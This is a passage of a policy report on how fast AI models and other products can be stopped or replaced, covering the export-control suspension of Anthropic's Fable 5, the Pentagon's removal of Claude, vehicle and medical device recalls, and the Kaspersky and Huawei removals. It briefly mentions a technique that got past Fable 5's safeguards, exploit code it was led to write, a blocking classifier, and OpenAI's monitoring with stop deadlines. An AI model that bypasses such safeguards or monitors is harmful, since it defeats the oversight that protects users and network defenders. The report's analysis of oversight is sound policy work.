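| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension |
| 9:26pm | Amazon posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10pm | Users have lost Fable 5 |

Anthropic therefore took between three and a half and just under five hours to carry out the written order, or up to nine hours counting from the phone call. By then Fable 5 had been available to the public for about three and a half days.

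Other companies' logs show different durations. Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI models, posted at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) lists the incident as resolved after two days and one hour, although the model stayed offline for more than two weeks after that. Netlify had presumably finished dealing with the failed requests, so its log doesn't show how long customers went without the model.

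### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon's report was probably the trigger but not the only reason. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier because it believed a foreign organisation with access to Mythos had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company revoked that organisation's access without needing the threat.

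Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites an official who told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to resolve the problem. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it is hard to know whether a quick offer to pause Fable 5 would have prevented the order.

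Anthropic objected to the evidence. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic later gave that task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company and arguing that the order took good tools away from people defending computer networks.

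An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. The official was worried about what the underlying model could do if someone got past its safeguards more completely, whereas Anthropic's tests showed that this bypass released nothing special. A harmless bypass could still be a reason to examine the safeguards more closely, but it seems weak grounds for an immediate shutdown, especially since the Commerce Department's own tests of Fable 5 had not revealed significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

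The company also objected to the procedure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It adds that if everyone had to withdraw models over one narrow bypass, essentially all new releases would stop. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other departments had not given the letter the formal review a licence application would receive, according to S&P Global (2026).

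It is unclear whether export law covers this kind of order. Foreign users of Fable 5 receive answers from a server without receiving the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the export bureau published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 stating that remote use of software is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Anthropic complied anyway, under threat of criminal and civil penalties.

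### What the return required

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. Agency heads then gradually approved the changes.

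Anthropic's main fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Building a classifier is presumably much quicker than training a new model.

Mythos 5 returned first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Officials could judge these users one by one, which they could not do for the public using Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

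The approved Mythos users therefore waited 14 days. Spencer Fane counts 18 days to the end of the controls, while the Atlantic Council counts 19 to the return of Fable 5. Some customers may have waited longer, because Anthropic restored its own services first and promised only that it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. But he did not define what counts as a breach or give Anthropic a way to appeal.

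Four members of Congress had asked him on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), what criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide and how long it would take. Without published answers, another company could not use the 19 days to predict how long its own system would be offline. The government had still not published its wider framework for reviewing new models by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026).

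### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept running, so many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. Fable 5 had also been available for only a few days, so most organisations had little time to become dependent on it. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast a supplier can withdraw a model than of how much disruption a withdrawal causes.

Some customers said they had relied on Fable 5 even so. Legion LegalTech, an AI company with employees in Canada, sued the US government and described the model as integral to building and operating its platform, according to MLex (2026). Al Carns, a British MP and former defence minister, said hospitals in Britain had been piloting it.

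The new classifier in the restored version of Fable 5 blocks harmless programming requests more often than before and sends them to Opus 4.8. A programmer whose work it repeatedly blocked therefore regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but not the full service. For that programmer, disruption time continued until Anthropic reduced the false alarms or the programmer found another way to do the work.

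### Why nobody can recall published weights

None of this would work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. The developer could publish a classifier like the one that brought Fable 5 back, but users could run the model without it.

A licence requirement is also weak once a model's file is public. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that export rules have so far not covered open-weight models because nobody can practically contain their distribution after publication. The White House's August 2026 framework for AI developers also excludes them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This leaves a gap because some of the most advanced open models come from Chinese companies that have no reason to volunteer for an American review.

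Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints. For example, a government could order cloud companies in its own country to stop hosting a model, which would cut off users who lack suitable computers. The order would do little to stop a hacker or a foreign army with its own servers. Because a published model can't be withdrawn, the decision to publish needs the scrutiny that a hosted model can receive after release.

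### Pausing a fleet and fixing it

The difference between stopping a system and repairing it is clearer with physical fleets. On 11 November 2026, California barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from its freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, its second such pause of the year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

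A week later, Waymo's cars were still carrying passengers on city streets. This partial stop removes the cars from the roads where the fault appeared and keeps most of the service, but the software must be able to handle a closed freeway before rides on those roads can resume. The logistics command could use the same kind of stop for documents about dangerous cargo.

A vehicle recall may not take vehicles off the road. Under US law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to tell the regulator within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy, but owners can usually keep driving while they wait for it. Waymo issued two safety recalls on the same day in 2026, and one still had no fix at the end of November, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

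The fix can also come before the recall. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo began installing corrected software on 20 December and had updated every car by 12 January, according to its paper *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). It announced the recall a month later. Measuring from the crashes to the recall would give about two months, twice as long as the repair took.

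Tesla sells most of its cars, so it cannot call them back to a depot, but it can send them new software over the internet. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving Beta software could cause them to break traffic rules. Tesla stopped giving the software to new users until it had a fix, but drivers who already had it could keep using it.

When a recall is done by software update, sending the update usually takes little of the total time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in August 2021 after crashes with parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled more than two million cars 28 months later, in December 2023, to add stronger warnings to inattentive drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation, into whether the remedy worked,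 because some updated cars had crashed. A completed recall is evidence that the cars have new software, but someone still has to check whether they are safer.

### How soon medical devices need correcting

Recalls of medical devices are also often repairs. The FDA counts a correction made where the device is, such as a software update, as a recall, along with the removal of a device from hospitals.

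*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls, and roughly 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation (tests on patients or their data).

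The 43% probably overstates how early problems appear. Many AI devices are new, and a device authorised six months before the study could only have had an early recall. The figure also counts recalls rather than devices, so one product with several early recalls counts several times. A device with no recall may have a fault that nobody has noticed, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis predictor, or one that its maker corrected without a recall. Still, the result is a good reason to watch a new device most closely in its first year, when hospitals are also learning how it behaves.

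### Legal duties to correct or stop

The EU AI Act sets deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to control critical infrastructure. The "provider", usually the company that developed the system, has most of the duties:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules | Immediately |
| Obey a national authority's order to correct, withdraw or recall a system | The period the authority sets, at most 15 working days |
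| Report a serious incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Report an incident in which someone may have died because of the system | 10 days |
| Report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. That year, EU legislators moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery, so most providers probably do not have to meet the deadlines yet.

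The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude, already apply. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it did this to a model like Fable 5, the provider would at least know which law applied and could challenge the decision in court.

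A reporting deadline does not limit how long users are exposed to a fault. A provider that learns of an incident on day 40 and reports it on day 55 has met the 15-day limit, even if users have been exposed to the fault for all 55 days. The requirement to act "immediately" is stricter, but it applies only once the provider has reason to think that its system breaks the rules.

In memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. By default, an agency must stop using any high-impact system that still lacks them after the deadline. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

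The deadline passed in April 2026, but an agency that missed it did not necessarily have to switch its system off. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide which claims to investigate for fraud, and has no appeals process in place by the deadline. It could have staff choose the claims instead, finish the appeals process before using the tool again, or ask for a waiver on the grounds that it cannot operate without the tool. The waiver is easier to justify the more the office depends on the tool, but the missing safeguard matters just as much to the people whose claims the tool flags.

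## Removing a model that an organisation depends on

When a benefits office has to switch off a fraud tool, its staff can go back to choosing which claims to check themselves. The US military had a harder problem in February 2026, when President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and the United States went to war with Iran the next day. Military analysts relied on the model to sort through intelligence. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and after a little over seven months it announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

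### The order

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not be able to restrict military operations. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. It thought that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance and that Claude was too unreliable for use in such weapons.

Ma (2026) reports in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that on 27 February Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

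Sources give different dates for the formal designation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth's written determination is dated 3 March and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. Military Times gives 3 March, while The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says* gives 5 March, probably because the news came out that day.

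The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The court dates her memo to 5 March, but CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it to 6 March and reports that senior leaders received it on 9 March. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their defence work.

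Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations. The unit requesting it had to show that there was no viable alternative to Claude and submit a plan for reducing the risk.

### Civilian agencies cut access within days

Most civilian agencies had no phase-out period, and many acted almost at once. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, on the day of Trump's announcement. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access four days later, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall.

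Some agencies blocked a model before working out the consequences. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, then on 2 March told employees to find out what depended on it and look for alternatives. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. Both blocks were fast, but nobody has published how long the affected work took to recover.

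The Pentagon kept Claude running while it installed replacements, so the seven months are the length of a planned withdrawal. Any particular team's work could have been disrupted for up to several months, or not at all.

### What people expected in February and March

Before the dispute came to a head, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Estimates of how long a replacement would take ranged from minutes to a year and a half.

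The shortest estimate came from a source close to Palantir, which runs the military's Maven Smart System, who told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected it to take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran away from Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

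Shortly before the ban, people familiar with the dispute gave two longer estimates to Defense One for *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). The longest estimate came from Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security. He told Reuters, in an article republished by Military Times, that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

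| Forecast | Who made it | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Scientific American, drawing on a source close to Palantir | Installing another model |
| More than a month | Cameron Stanley | The time before the transition starts |
| 3 months or longer | People familiar with the dispute | Getting a comparable tool back on classified networks |
| 6 months | Hegseth | Removing Claude (a deadline) |
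| 12 months or longer | People familiar with the dispute | Replacing the capability |
| 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders | Recertifying a replacement system |

Most of these forecasts could be right at once, because they cover different parts of the work. Stanley's forecast also changed as other outlets repeated it. heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reports that the replacement itself would take more than a month, which sounds much faster than needing a month just to start.

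### What happened

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 0 |
| 2 March | The Pentagon starts testing other models with expert users | 3 |
| 6 March | Davies allows 180 days for removal | 7 |
| 2 April | Davies issues a second memo and restarts the 180 days | 34 |
| 1 May | The Pentagon signs agreements with seven suppliers | 63 |
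| 10 September | Emil Michael puts the transition at about 90% | 195 |
| 29 September | The second 180 days run out | 214 |
| 5 October | The Pentagon states that it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that 25 people in five regional commands, all already heavy users of the Pentagon's AI tools, tried models from OpenAI, Google and others. They used a platform separate from Maven, so the tests did not interfere with operations. The models gave different answers to the same prompts, and changing the wording for each model improved the results.

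The agreements of 1 May covered networks that handle information classified up to secret. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists the suppliers as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. An agreement allows a company to supply a model, but engineers still have to install and test it.

Counting from the memo of 6 March, the removal took 213 days, 33 more than Davies first allowed, although her second memo had already extended the deadline by 27 days. The forecast of three months or longer was consistent with this outcome. The forecasts of a year or more look too long, at least for most of the work. The work may have gone faster than those forecasts partly because Palantir kept Maven and changed the model inside it, which presumably gave security assessors less to check than a new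 system would have. Officials were also under orders to hurry, and Hegseth had already created a board that could waive some of the Pentagon's own requirements.

The 90% is harder to interpret because Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, did not specify whether he was counting systems, users or requests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that officials claimed in August that close to 100% of the military systems that once used Claude's government version had replaced it. A tenth of the systems are unlikely to have gone back to Claude in the following month, so the two figures probably measure different things, or one is wrong.

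### Was Claude still in Maven?

Officials say that Maven switched early. Michael told Vincent on 10 September that all work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago", and the officials quoted in August also said that Maven no longer used Anthropic's tools.

A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, gives a different account. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that in the week before the 5 October announcement the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. Several sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven. The Pentagon's statement that use had ceased was a reply to the BBC's questions about this.

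The BBC did not report when Claude last ran inside Maven, so the contradiction is less direct than it first appears. Maven may have switched for most users while a few commands kept an older arrangement. Analysts may also have copied data from Maven into a separate tool that used Claude. But Michael claimed that all of the Maven work had moved, which allows for few exceptions.

Officials had reason to present the removal as nearly complete because they were defending the ban in court. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, some of whom may have preferred Claude or had only partial knowledge. Records of the requests that Maven sent to each model would settle how complete the removal was, but the Pentagon has not released any.

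### Orders took months to reach contractors

Part of the seven months passed before some contractors had formal instructions. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. The order was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors another seven weeks later, on 9 July, and told them to finish by 1 September so that it had time for paperwork before the Pentagon's deadline of 29 September. For a contractor that first heard of the requirement from this letter, the 180 days were divided as follows:

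180 days = 98 waiting for the letter + 54 for the removal + 28 for the laboratory's paperwork

Some contractors had longer than 54 days because they had received earlier notice. Many of the largest contractors received a letter from the Air Force in mid-July with the same September deadline, but within a month the Air Force told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything yet. It warned that this could change again with the court cases. A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary and said the order to remove Anthropic's products still applied across the department.

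Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. A software company may buy a component that sends some requests to Claude, and its customers may not know. The laboratory asked contractors to report any use by 1 August, which left 23 days for those who were only then hearing of it. Lockheed Martin expected only "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on just one language model.

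### Rebuilding what people had made with Claude

Maven contained prompts and workflows (series of automated steps) that people had built with Claude Code. Military Times reports that Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon risked losing agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

A prompt written for one model may work badly with another. Suppose the logistics command has a prompt that asks for a list of dangerous goods separated by semicolons, because its stock software reads lists in that format. The old model always returns only the list, but the new one sometimes adds an introductory sentence, which the stock software records as one of the goods. The output looks fine to a clerk, so the command may not notice the error until someone checks the stock records.

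Testing every prompt takes time even if most work. If the command has 40 prompts and tries each on 100 archived documents, it has 4,000 answers to grade for each candidate model. Experts who can grade 200 answers a day would need 20 working days. If ten prompts need rewriting, retesting them adds five more days. Comparing three candidates would take 60 working days, not counting any rewriting. The Pentagon had far more than 40 prompts, though it also had far more people.

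The connections to the rest of the military's software also needed work. Defense One's sources expected operators to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and reconsider how they shared data with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. Claude had been the easiest of the leading models to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud service. Google ran its models on its own cloud, while OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, had their main partnerships with Microsoft and Oracle. Moving a model to a different cloud can be a substantial project in itself.

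### Validation and security approval

The Pentagon could not assume that a model approved for office work was suitable for intelligence analysis on a classified network. The court's description of how the department approved each new version of Claude gives some idea of the checks involved. Cloud companies and the department ran security tests. In separate evaluations, they gave the model prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations.

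A replacement from another company needs at least as much checking, because testers have less experience with it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. Her estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the long waits for security authorisation elsewhere in the Pentagon.

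Later versions can arrive much faster. A Pentagon official said in August that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official did not say which network was involved or what "integrated" meant, so the figure cannot be compared directly with the months spent replacing Claude. Still, it suggests that much of the delay comes from bringing in a new supplier or changing the work built around a model.

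### Habits, reluctance and the courts

Like the logistics clerks after a change of model, military users lost some of their sense of which answers to check. Kahn worried that they would therefore trust a replacement too much at first. Users who had built the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn.

Many also did not want to switch. Staff and contractors told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some deliberately delayed switching because they were still building workflows with Claude. An official said that staff were complying anyway because nobody wanted to lose a career over it, and that some were now using Microsoft Excel to search data that Claude had previously searched for them.

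Delay also made sense to people who expected the ban to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle within six months. Contractors had to choose between switching fully to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. That choice affects cost as well as schedule, because being able to restore Claude quickly means maintaining two sets of prompts and connections.

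The court cases gave them some reason to wait. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Temporarily blocks the ban | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | |
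| 25 September | | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

The Californian judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The majority in Washington rejected that argument and thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that an overly restricted model might stop working during an operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk calls the result mixed because the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems while the Californian ruling on the wider restrictions stands. The Washington case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

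None of these rulings required the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and even the block of 26 March left it free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. Davies's second memo came a week later and was almost identical to the first, but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. She may have reissued it so that the removal did not depend on the designation the judge had just blocked. If so, the litigation explains most of the 27-day change in the deadline.

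The war also made a sudden change risky. Commanders could hardly take Maven offline for a month to test a different model while they were using it to choose targets. Installing the new model alongside the old one avoids the outage, but staff have to test and maintain both while they are already busy.

The 213 days cannot be divided among these causes, because many of them overlapped and nobody has published a project schedule. The deadline probably also affected how long the work took, since projects often take as long as their managers allow and the Pentagon declared this one finished six days after the final deadline. The work might have finished sooner under a three-month deadline, perhaps with less testing, and some teams might still be using Claude if there had been no deadline.

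### Did the replacements work as well?

Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than both. A senior official told Bloomberg, in the article The Star republished, that the power users had resisted the change less than expected. Both favourable accounts come from officials responsible for the switch, and the Pentagon has released no scores from its tests.

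Even a fair survey of users could be misleading. If the Pentagon stopped installing new versions of Claude after February, users in September were comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude, and could prefer ChatGPT because all the leading models had improved in the meantime. Users may also like a model that is fast and pleasant to work with but misses more of the important reports.

A better test would give the old and new models the same past intelligence reports, for which analysts had already established the answers, and count each model's errors. It would also measure how many of those errors analysts caught, since they knew Claude's habits better. The Pentagon may have done this privately. Without the results, it is impossible to tell whether performance fell during the change, or for how long.

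The scope of the 5 October statement is also unclear. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using Anthropic's Mythos model in August, on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to test military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. Either the agency had stopped by October or the Pentagon did not count this as use. Officials have also not said publicly how many exemptions Davies granted, how much the transition cost or how many contractors still had Claude in their products.

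Michael has acknowledged that the original dependence was a mistake. According to Fortune (2026), he told Hegseth before the ban that the Pentagon relied on one software provider and had no alternative, which he described as a "whoa moment" for its leaders.

### Kaspersky: 90 days to begin

The US government had previously ordered its agencies to remove an established supplier's software. On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove antivirus products made by Moscow-based Kaspersky Lab. The department feared that the Russian government could use the software to reach federal networks, which Kaspersky denied.

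Under the department's Binding Operational Directive 17-01, agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky software and 60 days to write a plan for removing it. They had to begin carrying out the plan after 90 days, on 12 December 2017. The directive set no common date for finishing, although people sometimes describe it as a 90-day removal. Congress set a legal deadline by banning federal use of Kaspersky products from 1 October 2018, a little over a year after the directive, but many agencies probably finished long before then.

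The job was fairly small. A department official told Congress in November 2017 that about 15% of reporting agencies had found Kaspersky software. Antivirus programs from different companies do much the same thing, and few employees build anything on top of them, so an administrator can often replace one with another without changing how anyone works.

The directive also left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which would have been much harder to find. Congress's ban was broader and covered products that Kaspersky had only partly developed. The Pentagon's instructions on Anthropic were similarly broad, and Breaking Defense expected contractors to struggle even to compile an accurate inventory.

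### Huawei: years of work on masts and networks

Replacing telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE has taken far longer. A US law of March 2020 created a programme to pay smaller phone and internet companies to remove it. Each company was supposed to finish within a year of receiving its first payment. But the approved costs came to nearly $5 billion, and Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission could initially pay about 40% of each company's costs. Congress provided the rest in December 2024, and many companies were still replacing equipment in 2025.

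The British government chose a longer schedule from the start. In July 2020 it told mobile operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected its restrictions on Huawei to delay the country's 5G networks by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Operators originally had until January 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, which directs calls and data. The government extended that deadline to December 2023, but BT, one of the largest operators, still missed it.

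| Removal | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, US civilian agencies | 90 days to begin | A legal ban took effect after about 12½ months |
| Claude, Pentagon | 6 months to finish | Officials declared it complete after a little over 7 months |
| Huawei, smaller US networks | 1 year from first payment | Full funding arrived more than 4½ years after the law, with work unfinished |
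| Huawei, British 5G networks | About 7½ years to finish | The final deadline is the end of 2027, and BT missed an earlier one for the core |

### Why the durations differ so much

Physical work explains much of the difference in time between the Huawei case and the two software cases. A crew has to visit each mast, take down the old equipment, install the new and check the signal, often while the network stays in service. Engineers can remotely replace a model or an antivirus program on thousands of computers. Early 5G equipment also worked closely with 4G equipment from the same manufacturer, so an operator that replaced one often had to replace both.

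Money was also a bigger obstacle to removing Huawei equipment. A small rural phone company may be unable to start without a grant, and a deadline does not help if the grant covers only 40% of the cost. The Pentagon already had large agreements with several AI companies and could pay for a fast transition. Its harder problem was getting their models approved and working on classified networks.

Claude was easier to replace than a phone network but harder to replace than antivirus software, because users had built workflows around it. If an agency changes its antivirus program, its documents and spreadsheets still work. A new language model can change the output of every workflow that depends on it, and people have to judge whether the new output is good enough. That judgement takes longest when the results are important and the right answer is not obvious, as in intelligence analysis.

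The planned timelines also reflect how much risk officials would accept while the old product stayed in use. Britain could have ordered its operators to remove Huawei's equipment in two years, but its security advisers considered the risk manageable for longer, and operators had warned that a rapid removal could leave customers without a signal. The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk but kept using it in a war for months, presumably because commanders thought losing it suddenly would be worse. A government that discovered active sabotage in any of these products would probably disconnect it the same day and accept the disruption.

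## What preparation saves, and how to estimate a schedule

The Pentagon could have done some of its seven months of work following the ban on Claude in advance. While Claude was still running normally, officials could have authorised a second supplier, and teams could have saved test cases for their prompts. Such preparation costs money every year, even if it is never needed, so an organisation has to decide how much to pay for.

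### Seven preparations and their costs

| Preparation | Clock it shortens | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract already in place | Time to field, and disruption time if the buyer needs a replacement | Less freedom to set terms | Officials' accounts |
| Documented interfaces | Time to field and disruption time | Engineering time and upkeep | A few cases that don't isolate the effect |
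| Second authorised supplier | Disruption time | Two sets of prompts, tests and approvals | A few cases, mostly of organisations without one |
| Saved test sets | Time to field and disruption time | Experts' time to build and update them | Argument, plus examples of their use |
| Written stop conditions and a named decision-maker | Exposure time (decision) | Monitoring and false alarms | Company targets, and one incident that overran |
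| Rehearsed rollback | Exposure time (execution) | Staff time, and servers for the old version | Argument, plus failures without rehearsal |
| Practised manual fallback | Disruption time | Staff hours | Argument only |

A contract already in place helps most when it covers several suppliers. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates terms for the whole federal government, and that August it reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to GAO. When the president banned Anthropic six months later, agencies could still order from the other two. The drawback is that an existing contract may not allow an agency to add requirements it needs, as FEMA's planning team found when it could not require testing after the award.

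Documented interfaces let a different company's engineers connect a new component. In January 2026 the Department of War ordered its programme managers to insist on them, but the order doesn't show that they save time. The English hospital network is a better example, because it had already standardised its systems and could set up its AI tool once for all its trusts. Documented interfaces also make it easier to leave a supplier that falls behind. A senior GSA official told GAO that today's AI companies resemble the search engines of the early 2000s, and that agencies should avoid committing to one that could lose out to competitors, as AltaVista did.

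A second supplier saves time only if its model is already authorised, connected and tested. Many Fable 5 customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 on the evening Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 is also an Anthropic model, so it would not have helped an agency that had to stop using Anthropic altogether.

The logistics command can estimate what a second supplier is worth. Suppose it has a 5% chance each year of losing its main supplier. In the invented example, a 17-week disruption without a second supplier left about 35,700 documents unread. If a second supplier cut the disruption to one week, only 2,100 would go unread. On average, that would mean 5% × 33,600 = 1,680 fewer unread documents a year. The clerks can read 100 a day, so the second supplier is worth up to about 17 days of their work each year, and more if an unread document might concern explosives.

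Saved test sets are past inputs with answers that experts have checked. Uber tests new models on historical data, and GSA repeats the same tests on chatbots, so the practice works at some scale, though their accounts don't include how much time it saves. The sets also need updating, because if the command's shipping forms change, a model that passes last year's test could still fail on current documents.

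Enforcing written stop conditions takes extra computing. The monitoring behind OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for dismissing alerts adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The deadline does not guarantee a fast stop, since staff took hours to halt a flagged research run a month after OpenAI announced the deadline.

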